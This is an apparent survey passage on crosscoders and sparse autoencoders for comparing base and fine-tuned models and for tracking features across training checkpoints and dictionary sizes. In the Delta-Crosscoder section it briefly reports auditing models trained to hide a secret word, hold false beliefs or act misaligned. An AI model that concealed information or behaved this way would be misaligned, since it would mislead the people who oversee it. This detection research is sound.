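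$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

In the original version, training minimises both reconstruction errors together with an L1 penalty on everything the features add:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

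If only the chat model uses feature $i$, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore indicate whether the models share the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare them with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

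They call a feature base-only if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. If a feature's direction has length 0.2 in the base model and 1.6 in the chat model, then $\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.4/1.6) \approx 0.94$, so the feature is chat-only. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) instead divides one length by the sum of both, which gives $1.6/1.8 \approx 0.89$. With the same cut-off of 0.9, the feature would not count as chat-only, so counts of model-specific features are comparable only if they use the same formula.

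A feature's vectors can have equal lengths in two models but point in different directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a model that sends each token through only some of its weights with one that uses all of them. It counted 18,940 features as shared based on length, but many of them had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and some had opposite ones. This doesn't prove that those features differ, because models with different architectures may store the same property in different directions. A low cosine would be more worrying between a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations start out aligned.

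A label attached to feature $i$ can refer to the same index in every model that the crosscoder covers, without matching. The crosscoder has no encoder or decoder for a model released later, and if the researcher trains a new crosscoder that includes that model, the old indices are lost. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead fits new models to a frozen shared dictionary, which keeps the old labels but adds no index for a feature that only the new model has. Covering more models from the start also takes more compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about 6 hours on one A100 graphics card for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and 12 hours for three.

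### Chat-only features that the base model also has

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the L1 penalty, the length test classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them weren't specific to the chat model. The penalty can cause this misclassification in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's base direction because the base model uses the feature weakly. Suppose that on some token a concept adds a vector of length 0.5 to the base activation and one of length 1.5 to the chat activation, in the same direction. If the crosscoder rebuilds them with lengths $b$ and $c$, this part of the loss is

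$$(0.5 - b)^2 + (1.5 - c)^2 + \lambda(b + c)$$

At the minimum, each length is $\lambda/2$ below its true value, or zero if the true value is smaller than that. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, so the relative norm difference is 1. The true lengths would give 0.83, which is outside the chat-only range.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a chat-only feature and one or more separate features for the base model to represent a concept that both models share. The L1 penalty is the same whether one feature adds a vector to each model or two features each add one of those vectors, so training does not favor the single feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1. A researcher who had labelled the base-only feature of such a pair would wrongly conclude that the chat model had lost the concept.

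Their test for both errors, latent scaling, ignores the base decoder. It takes what the feature adds to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\|\beta f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{base}}\big\|^2$$

The same calculation on the chat activations gives $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\beta_i^{\text{base}}/\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder's chat vector has length 1. If nothing else in the activations points along it, $\beta_i^{\text{base}}$ is 0.5 and $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ is 1.5, which gives the correct ratio of 1/3 even though the base vector has length zero.

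The researchers find the cause by repeating the test separately on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. The missing concept is in the error if the cause is shrinkage, and in the reconstruction if the cause is decoupling, because in that case other features have supplied it.

Their remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values in each batch and sets the rest to zero. It has no length penalty that could shrink a weak direction to zero, and a decoupled concept uses two of the limited nonzero values instead of one. Most of its chat-only features passed the latent-scaling test. They include one that fires when the user states something false and one that fires on questions about the model's own experiences.

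The researchers also added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result and measured the distance from the chat model's normal predictions. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference, ranked by that difference. Near the start of the answer, adding the upper half reduced the distance by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important features.

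But BatchTopK may have a drawback for labels. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs with different seeds and checked whether the 50 features with the largest ablation effects recurred. In Gemma-2-2B, 97% recurred with an L1 penalty and 72.5% with BatchTopK. In Pythia-160M, the figures were 96.5% and 9.5%. These tests didn't include crosscoders, but they are a reason to train a BatchTopK crosscoder with two different seeds before relying on its most important features.

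The length test can mislead even without an L1 penalty. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, warns that training may split one shared mechanism across several features. As a control, it trains a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure.

Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Each feature has one value per token, which both models share. If fine-tuning makes an old refusal feature fire on new prompts, the crosscoder may need a second, chat-only feature for those prompts. Galichin and colleagues found many such changes with a fixed dictionary, so some chat-only features are probably old directions. Comparing each chat-only direction with the base model's other decoder directions would identify some of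 them.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour considerably while changing few of its activations, so a crosscoder may miss the new features altogether. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that BatchTopK favours the features that reduce reconstruction error most. If a common feature fires on one token in ten and an equally strong new one fires on one in a thousand, including the common feature reduces the total error a hundred times more.

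Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2$$

Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, and $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary reserved for differences. The other 20% helps reconstruct both models but is left out of this loss, so it can't absorb the changes. The researchers also added text on which the models are likely to differ. They drew 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers.

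The method was tested on ten models with deliberately trained behaviours, such as false beliefs, hiding a secret word and emergent misalignment. Steering each model with the three reserved features that had the most extreme relative norms reproducibly changed the trained behaviours. Other crosscoders found no features with comparable effects, but a simpler method that compares activations without a dictionary did equally well.

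The loss is designed to push differences into the reserved features, so a lopsided norm alone proves little, and steering is the main evidence here. The method seems better suited to finding features that need new labels than to preserving old labels, because it sets aside only 3,400 to 4,000 of its roughly 17,000 to 20,000 features for what the models share.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

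Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. They took Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each and chose checkpoints where the activations or accuracy on grammar tests had changed sharply. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on sets of two or three checkpoints.

For each feature and checkpoint $c$, they estimated the indirect effect $\text{IE}_i^c$. This is how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. The relative indirect effect compares checkpoints:

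$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

The table gives this value for four features of Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature | Label | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3852 | "man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
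| 10523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model seems to rely less on particular word pieces and more on grammatical categories as training continues. Each label refers to the same index at all three checkpoints, but a researcher can't tell from the label when the feature matters. Feature 3852, for example, contributed at the first and last checkpoints but hardly at all at the middle one. The values in each row add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature's effect was ever large. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

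Separate decoders also show how a feature's vector changes. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe these changes as rotation and scaling, and use a crosscoder to follow features in an image model trained on one task after another. If a vector shrinks to zero, the layer no longer encodes the feature, but if it only rotates, the layer may still encode the feature fully while later layers fail to read it. A label for what makes the feature fire could then still be right even though the feature no longer affects the output.

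*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) compares a dictionary that spans checkpoints with separate ones. The dictionaries describe the weights of the readout instead of activations. The readout is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token that turns the model's final activation into scores for the next token. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M with 8,192 features per dictionary.

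| | One dictionary for 32 checkpoints | 32 separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.776 | 0.729–0.824 |
| Average active features per row | about 204 | 925–1,150 |
| Parameters | 403 million | 12.6 million each, 403 million in total |
| Same index at every checkpoint | Yes | No |

The spanning dictionary explains a similar share of the variance with about a fifth of the active features, but it saves no parameters. It can also be adapted to a checkpoint between two it covers with little computation. He and colleagues averaged the encoders and decoders of the two neighbouring checkpoints, and the variance explained stayed within 0.011 of its usual level on eight checkpoints from step 10,000 onwards. This doesn't work for a checkpoint after the last one covered, because it has a neighbour on only one side.

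A shared index still doesn't make a feature's history a fact about the model alone. He and colleagues classified features by how their decoder lengths changed over training. They then refitted the dictionary for Pythia-160M with different sparsity weights:

| Sparsity weight | Early-decaying features | Persistent features | Late-emerging features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43.2% | 1.2% | 55.0% |
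| 1.0 | 27.8% | 43.4% | 28.3% |
| 1.8 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 10.0% |

The measured share of early-decaying features depends on which checkpoints the dictionary covers. In Pythia-1B, it was 24% when the dictionary covered training from the start, but 0.02% when it began at step 256. The period of greatest overall change hardly depended on the dictionary, falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. A researcher can therefore date the overall change with more confidence than the appearance or disappearance of a single labelled feature.

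### Separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints

A crosscoder gives each feature the same underlying value at every checkpoint, so it can't directly show that a feature has started firing on other tokens. Separate dictionaries can, if the researcher can match their features. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a new TopK SAE for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from the untrained network to step 143,000. They kept the features that fired on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 tokens.

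They matched features between consecutive checkpoints one-to-one by activation correlation and accepted correlations of at least 0.5, which is a fairly loose standard. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, a correlation of 0.5 means only about half of their firings coincide. A precise label for one of them could be wrong on half the tokens that activate the other.

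A feature counted as persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Pythia-160M had 51 such features and Pythia-410M had 49. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

To test the importance of the persistent features, the researchers ablated them all together and measured the increase in the model's loss. They did the same with two control groups of about the same size. One contained less persistent features that, like the persistent ones, tend to fire wherever many narrower features fire. The other contained features that fire about as often as the persistent ones but have no such narrower features beneath them. The table shows the increases in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

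| Features ablated together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, with many narrower features | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Similar firing rate, without narrower features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The persistent features matter more than either control group in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, their interval overlaps with that of the less persistent group, so the extra effect of persistence is uncertain.

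In Pythia-160M, ablating the 32 persistent features with medium- or high-confidence labels together raised the loss by only 0.001. Ablating the other 19, which mostly responded to corrupted characters and text fragments, raised it by 0.91, though the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55).

Stecher and colleagues also found that firing patterns settle before decoder directions. At step 1,000, the persistent features already fired much as they would at the end of training, but their directions were close to random compared with the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionaries raised the loss by 0.96 in Pythia-160M, about as much as removing the features.

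The selection rule exaggerates this contrast. The researchers chose persistent features by the correlation of their firing patterns from one checkpoint to the next, not by direction, so the group excludes features with stable directions but changing firing patterns. Repeating the comparison with features chosen by decoder cosine would show how much of the difference remains.

Scores based on firing patterns at step 1,000 also helped predict which features would persist. About 80% of the time, a feature that later persisted scored higher than one that didn't. The scores are of limited use for deciding which labels to write early, since only 4 of the 37 highest-scoring features in Pythia-160M persisted.

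### Births and deaths in an unchanged model

Stecher and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has no match at the next checkpoint, and as newly born if it has no match at the previous one. But they also trained a new dictionary between the two checkpoints, and a new dictionary can lose or gain features even if the model stays the same.

Apparent deaths are therefore weaker evidence than long chains of matches. Suppose a model keeps a feature throughout training and each new dictionary has a 60% chance of recovering it. The chance of recovering it at all of the next three checkpoints is $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$, and at all of the next five about 0.08, so most permanent features would seem to die. The 51 persistent features could be a large undercount, but each of them was matched across several retrained dictionaries.

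Retraining could also explain part of the difference between broad and narrow features. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. Song and colleagues found a gap in the same direction between seeds at a single checkpoint, with frequent features matching much better than rare ones.

The reported burst of early births needs a similar correction. Stecher and colleagues found that births per training step fell about fortyfold after the first 1,000 steps. But the second phase lasts 9,000 steps, and each of the first two phases includes just one retraining. If every retraining created the same number of false births, dividing by the number of steps would by itself produce a ninefold fall. The totals for each phase are a fairer comparison. Weighted by the number of tokens on which the new features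 fire, births in Pythia-160M fell from about 1.29 million to 154,000, so a constant amount of retraining noise can't explain the whole burst.

To measure the noise from retraining, a researcher can train a second dictionary on the same checkpoint, say step 80,000, with a different seed, match the two dictionaries by the usual rule and record the share $s$ of features with a match. The researcher should then compare the share $m$ with a match at step 120,000 with $s$, not with 100%. If $m$ is 0.60, an $s$ of 0.62 means that retraining accounts for nearly all the apparent deaths, while an $s$ of 0.95 means that most of them reflect a change in the model.

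If recovery by a new dictionary were independent of survival in the model, the surviving share would be about $m/s$, or 0.97 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. Frequent features probably survive more often and are recovered more often, so the researcher should calculate the ratio separately for features of different frequency. The baseline also has to resemble the main comparison. If the dictionaries at successive checkpoints all start from the same random values, a baseline that starts from different values will overstate the noise.

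To decide whether a particular feature has died, the researcher needs several dictionaries for each checkpoint. A death is credible if the feature appears in nearly all the dictionaries for the old checkpoint and in none for the new one. A birth is credible if the pattern is reversed.

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with independent initialisations, three more for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M, and with an SAE trained on more data. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and in Pythia-410M they always had a larger ablation effect than the less persistent group. This shows that the group's size and collective importance are reproducible, but not that it contains the same features each time, because two runs could each find about 50 persistent features with few in common. Carrying a label over requires knowing how often individual features recur,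 which the replication doesn't report.

A large ablation effect can't be used in place of that rate. At a middle layer of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounts for about 93% of the variance in activations. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction from many combinations of features, and each seed produces its own combination. Removing one feature from such a combination has a large effect, partly because the features' unwanted components no longer cancel. Among the 50 features with the largest effects, only 9% had a match in another run.

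Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information relevant to prediction, and this can still be true of a dictionary as a whole. In Delisle and Tan's tests, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation across all features, and the reversal appeared only at the top of the ranking. Training the SAE without the dominant direction and adding it back afterwards raised the recurrence of the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Stecher and colleagues used TopK SAEs on the same model, so their ablation results may include some of these seed-dependent features, although long chains of matches should have excluded many of them.

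Measurements that don't use a dictionary can help show whether the model itself changed. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The largest activation value in that layer also fell, from 108 to 15, so the model itself had changed. Training the final SAE on ten times as much data made almost no difference, giving 38 active features instead of 37. But replacing the layer's activations with the original SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. The SAE therefore no longer described the layer adequately, and the missing features could still have been in the model.

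## Feature splitting and the lack of a fixed set of units

Researchers who replace a dictionary often make the new one larger, because larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Labels then become harder to move, since one old feature may correspond to several new ones.

Bricken and colleagues found an example of what they called feature splitting in their small language model's features for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, `A/0/45`, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, three features together covered the same tokens. `A/1/2357` fires mainly on letters and `A/1/2364` on digits. The third, `A/1/1544`, responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text (ordinary readable characters), though this pattern was not obvious at first. A dictionary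 of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

### Where the old label should go

Suppose a researcher has labelled `A/0/45` "base64 text" and now moves to the dictionary of 4,096 features. Where the label should go depends on the matching rule. In an invented example, the old feature fires on 1,000 tokens, always with strength 1, and each of these tokens activates exactly one of the three new features.

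| New feature | Tokens on which it fires | Cosine with the old feature's values, all tokens | Same cosine, only on the new feature's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 600 | 0.77 | 1 |
| ASCII text | 250 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Digits | 150 | 0.39 | 1 |

If each old label goes to its nearest neighbour, the letters feature gets the label "base64 text". That label implies that the feature fires on 1,000 tokens, but it fires on only 600. The other two features get no label, although the researcher already knew something about both.

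A one-to-one assignment has the same problem. It also passes on at most 512 labels, so at least seven eighths of the new dictionary stays unlabelled however good the matches are. If another old feature also resembles the letters feature, the assignment may give "base64 text" to the ASCII feature instead, because that raises the total match score.

A one-to-many rule accepts every new feature above a threshold. With ordinary cosine and a threshold of 0.7, it would still accept only the letters feature, because a narrow feature can't score high against a broad one. Bricken and colleagues therefore used a masked cosine. They compared two features only on the tokens where the first fires, then only on those where the second fires, and kept the higher value. They connected the features if that value exceeded about 0.4. In the example, all three new features score 1 and inherit the label.

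This is the best of the three results, but the label "base64 text" is now too broad for every feature that has it. On the digits feature, it would be right for 150 tokens and wrong for 850. The researcher could keep the old label as a category ("part of base64 text") and write a new label for what distinguishes each feature. The masked cosine can also overstate a match, since a narrow feature can score 1 against any broad feature that always fires alongside it.

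Unlike the copies of an inlined helper function, the new base64 features each cover only part of the old one, and no record links them to it, because the researchers trained the two dictionaries separately.

The connections between features at different dictionary sizes don't always form a tree, because features can merge as well as split. Bricken and colleagues found both in a group of features for mathematical and scientific writing. When two features merge, parts of both old labels may apply to the new one.

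### Why the general feature disappears

The larger dictionary had room to keep the general base64 feature and add narrower ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that the training objective prevents this. In an optimal dictionary of the kind Dorrell analyses, no feature is active only when another feature is. If the dictionary kept a general base64 feature, an "ASCII text in base64" feature would break this rule. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the network itself lacks the general concept.

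The L1 penalty can be lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for base64 and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for encoded text, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A token with both properties has the activation $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction gives both the value 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single combined feature in the direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same activation with the value $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the combined feature, and the general encoded-text feature stays at zero on this token.

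Sometimes the general feature remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases it appears to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem "feature absorption". In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", supplies the missing first-letter information.

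To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best indicates a word starts with S. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating 1085 affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

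### A good match with a false label

Absorption can make the matching methods described so far give misleading results. Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four known features with perpendicular directions. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE recovered them perfectly. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The SAE's latent for feature 0 still had exactly the right decoder direction, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present.

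Suppose a researcher had labelled feature 0 in the first dictionary and matched it to its counterpart in the second. The decoder cosine would be 1, but the new feature would not fire on 5 of every 25 inputs the label describes, so the label would be false for those inputs. If both features always fired with the same strength, their activation correlation would be about 0.87, which is still high enough to pass most thresholds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a related result, that a dictionary can approximate activations well without determining which features should be active on each of them.

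Changing the size of a real dictionary can produce the same error. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes dictionaries of several sizes trained on a small language model of children's stories. One feature in the 300-feature dictionary fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". The corresponding feature in the 1,000-feature dictionary did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone who copied the label "female words" from the smaller dictionary to the larger one would probably not notice the change, because the feature's strongest examples would still be female words.

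A direct check is to collect the tokens on which the old feature fired and count how many also activate the new one. Sampling random passages on which the new feature does not fire is a poor substitute, because few would contain "Lily".

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to measure how common absorption is, because the correct answers are known. They took words that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter features missed, and counted a case if a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or where the main feature fires weakly. First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption, since every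 word has a first letter and many words have their own feature.

Ordinary splitting is easier to handle. For example, one dictionary had separate features for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a problem in itself, because a researcher can find both features and label them accurately.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries of any size meet their standard for canonical units (unique, complete and atomic). To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. Inserting a feature adds its term to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature is novel, because it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information already in the smaller SAE, and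 they call it a reconstruction feature.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so the paper uses decoder cosine similarity as a shortcut. It counts a feature in a larger dictionary as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller one is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. It bases both thresholds on which features reduced reconstruction error when added to the smaller dictionary. The large difference between the thresholds suggests that a threshold for transferring labels may not work on another model either.

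Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 features in the smallest. Adding these novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its most similar features have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. No old label fits such a feature, so the researcher has to write a new one.

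Retraining alone probably explains little of this. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of features had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. That is much higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia, but the matching rule here is looser because it compares only decoders and lets several features share a counterpart.

Reconstruction features must be swapped in rather than added. Leask and colleagues connected every pair of features whose cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. By adding novel features and swapping groups, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, so the larger dictionary represented similar information more sparsely.

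Some groups contained one old feature and several new ones, as with base64. In others, a new feature was close to several old ones. Leask and colleagues explain the second case with colours and shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". The old labels "blue" and "square" are then both correct for the new feature, but each is incomplete.

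### Taking "Einstein" apart

If some features in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to break them down further. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Their meta-SAE used 2,304 meta-features to describe the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four per direction on average and explained 55.47% of the variance.

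A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-features of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o mini was given the explanations of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five features they described. It was right for 73% of 1,000 random features, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

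The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing their directions with the closest ones from that dictionary and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. This supports the view that some features in large dictionaries are combinations of features from smaller ones.

The evidence that features are not atomic is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE left nearly half of the variance unexplained. Two directions can also share a component because the model treats two things similarly, even if it builds neither from parts. And some of the parts may come from absorption. If the SAE has merged "starts with E" into its Einstein feature, as another merged "starts with S" into "short", the meta-SAE is separating what the first SAE had merged. That would show that the dictionary's features are compound, but not whether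 the model itself has simpler units.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and their methods do not identify canonical units or determine which dictionary size to use.

### Concepts without natural boundaries

A continuous concept may have no correct number of features. A compass direction, for example, can take any value on a circle, so any division into "north", "north-east" and so on is a convention. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how SAEs handle such concepts. A feature manifold is a continuous shape, such as a circle or sphere, on which the concept's possible values lie.

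In one experiment, SAEs trained on points from a circle covered it with more and shorter arcs as the number of features grew, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. A label such as "between north and east" would be roughly right for one of four features but too broad for one of 24. A circle has no natural starting point, so training with another seed could put the boundaries elsewhere.

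Michaud and colleagues then asked how an SAE should divide $N$ features among all the concepts in its data. If concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it receives $n_i$ features, the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

One feature is enough to represent a discrete concept. An SAE trained only on discrete concepts would learn one feature for each of the $N$ most common. A larger SAE would keep these features and add others for rarer concepts, so every label from the smaller SAE would still describe a feature in the larger one.

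Manifolds can change this because extra features keep reducing the loss. Suppose that frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss for each concept falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

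With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times larger multiplies the number of discovered concepts by only about five. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of a dictionary's 100 million features, and the dictionary discovered only 3 million concepts.

Real dictionaries may not behave this way. The points on the circle were all the same distance from the centre, but real concepts also vary in intensity. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. They consider this probably the strongest argument against their worry. They also found few features with nearly identical neighbours in Gemma Scope dictionaries, although finely divided manifolds should produce them. In one dictionary where they examined the closest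 pairs, the neighbours were all dead features. They leave the question open, so manifolds are a reason to doubt that a fixed set of features exists, but they don't rule it out.

### The argument from non-canonical units

These findings suggest a general argument against permanent labels for features:

1. A label needs a unit to attach to.
2. The units in a dictionary vary with its size and training.
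3. No size is privileged.
4. Therefore, no dictionary index can be a permanent identifier.

The unit that a label needs doesn't have to come from a dictionary. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for "starts with S" using a list of words and the model's activations. A researcher can use the same list to train a probe on another model, and it will test for the same property. But this works only for concepts that someone has already thought of. Nobody would have made a list of base64 strings that encode ASCII text before a dictionary revealed the distinction between these and other base64 strings.

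Recent results suggest that a core of features is stable, although many others vary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In dictionaries of about 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data.

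The 70% survival rate is consistent with the 43% of novel features in GPT-2 because the two figures measure different things. Peng and colleagues measured how many features of small dictionaries survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues measured how many features of a larger dictionary are new. Even if all 4,096 features of a small dictionary survived, they would make up only about 3% of a dictionary with 131,072. Survival matters more for someone moving labels, and 70% is encouraging, although about three in ten labels still lose their match at one or more of the larger sizes.

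Peng and colleagues followed hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and found that some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and reappeared at a still larger size. Recovery at every level of the hierarchies was best in the two largest dictionaries, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 features. It is therefore worth keeping the label of a general feature that disappears.

Their theory explains this by assuming that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set of atomic features. As a dictionary grows, it then recovers more of them, starting with the most common, and eventually includes both general and specific features. Dorrell's analysis seems to rule out including both, but the two analyses study different objectives. An L1 penalty increases with each additional active feature. With a fixed limit of $K$, a general feature can stay active without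 a penalty as long as the total number of active features remains within the limit. This may be why Peng and colleagues stress that the sparsity has to suit the data. If the limit is too low, specific features displace general ones here too, and Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK SAEs.

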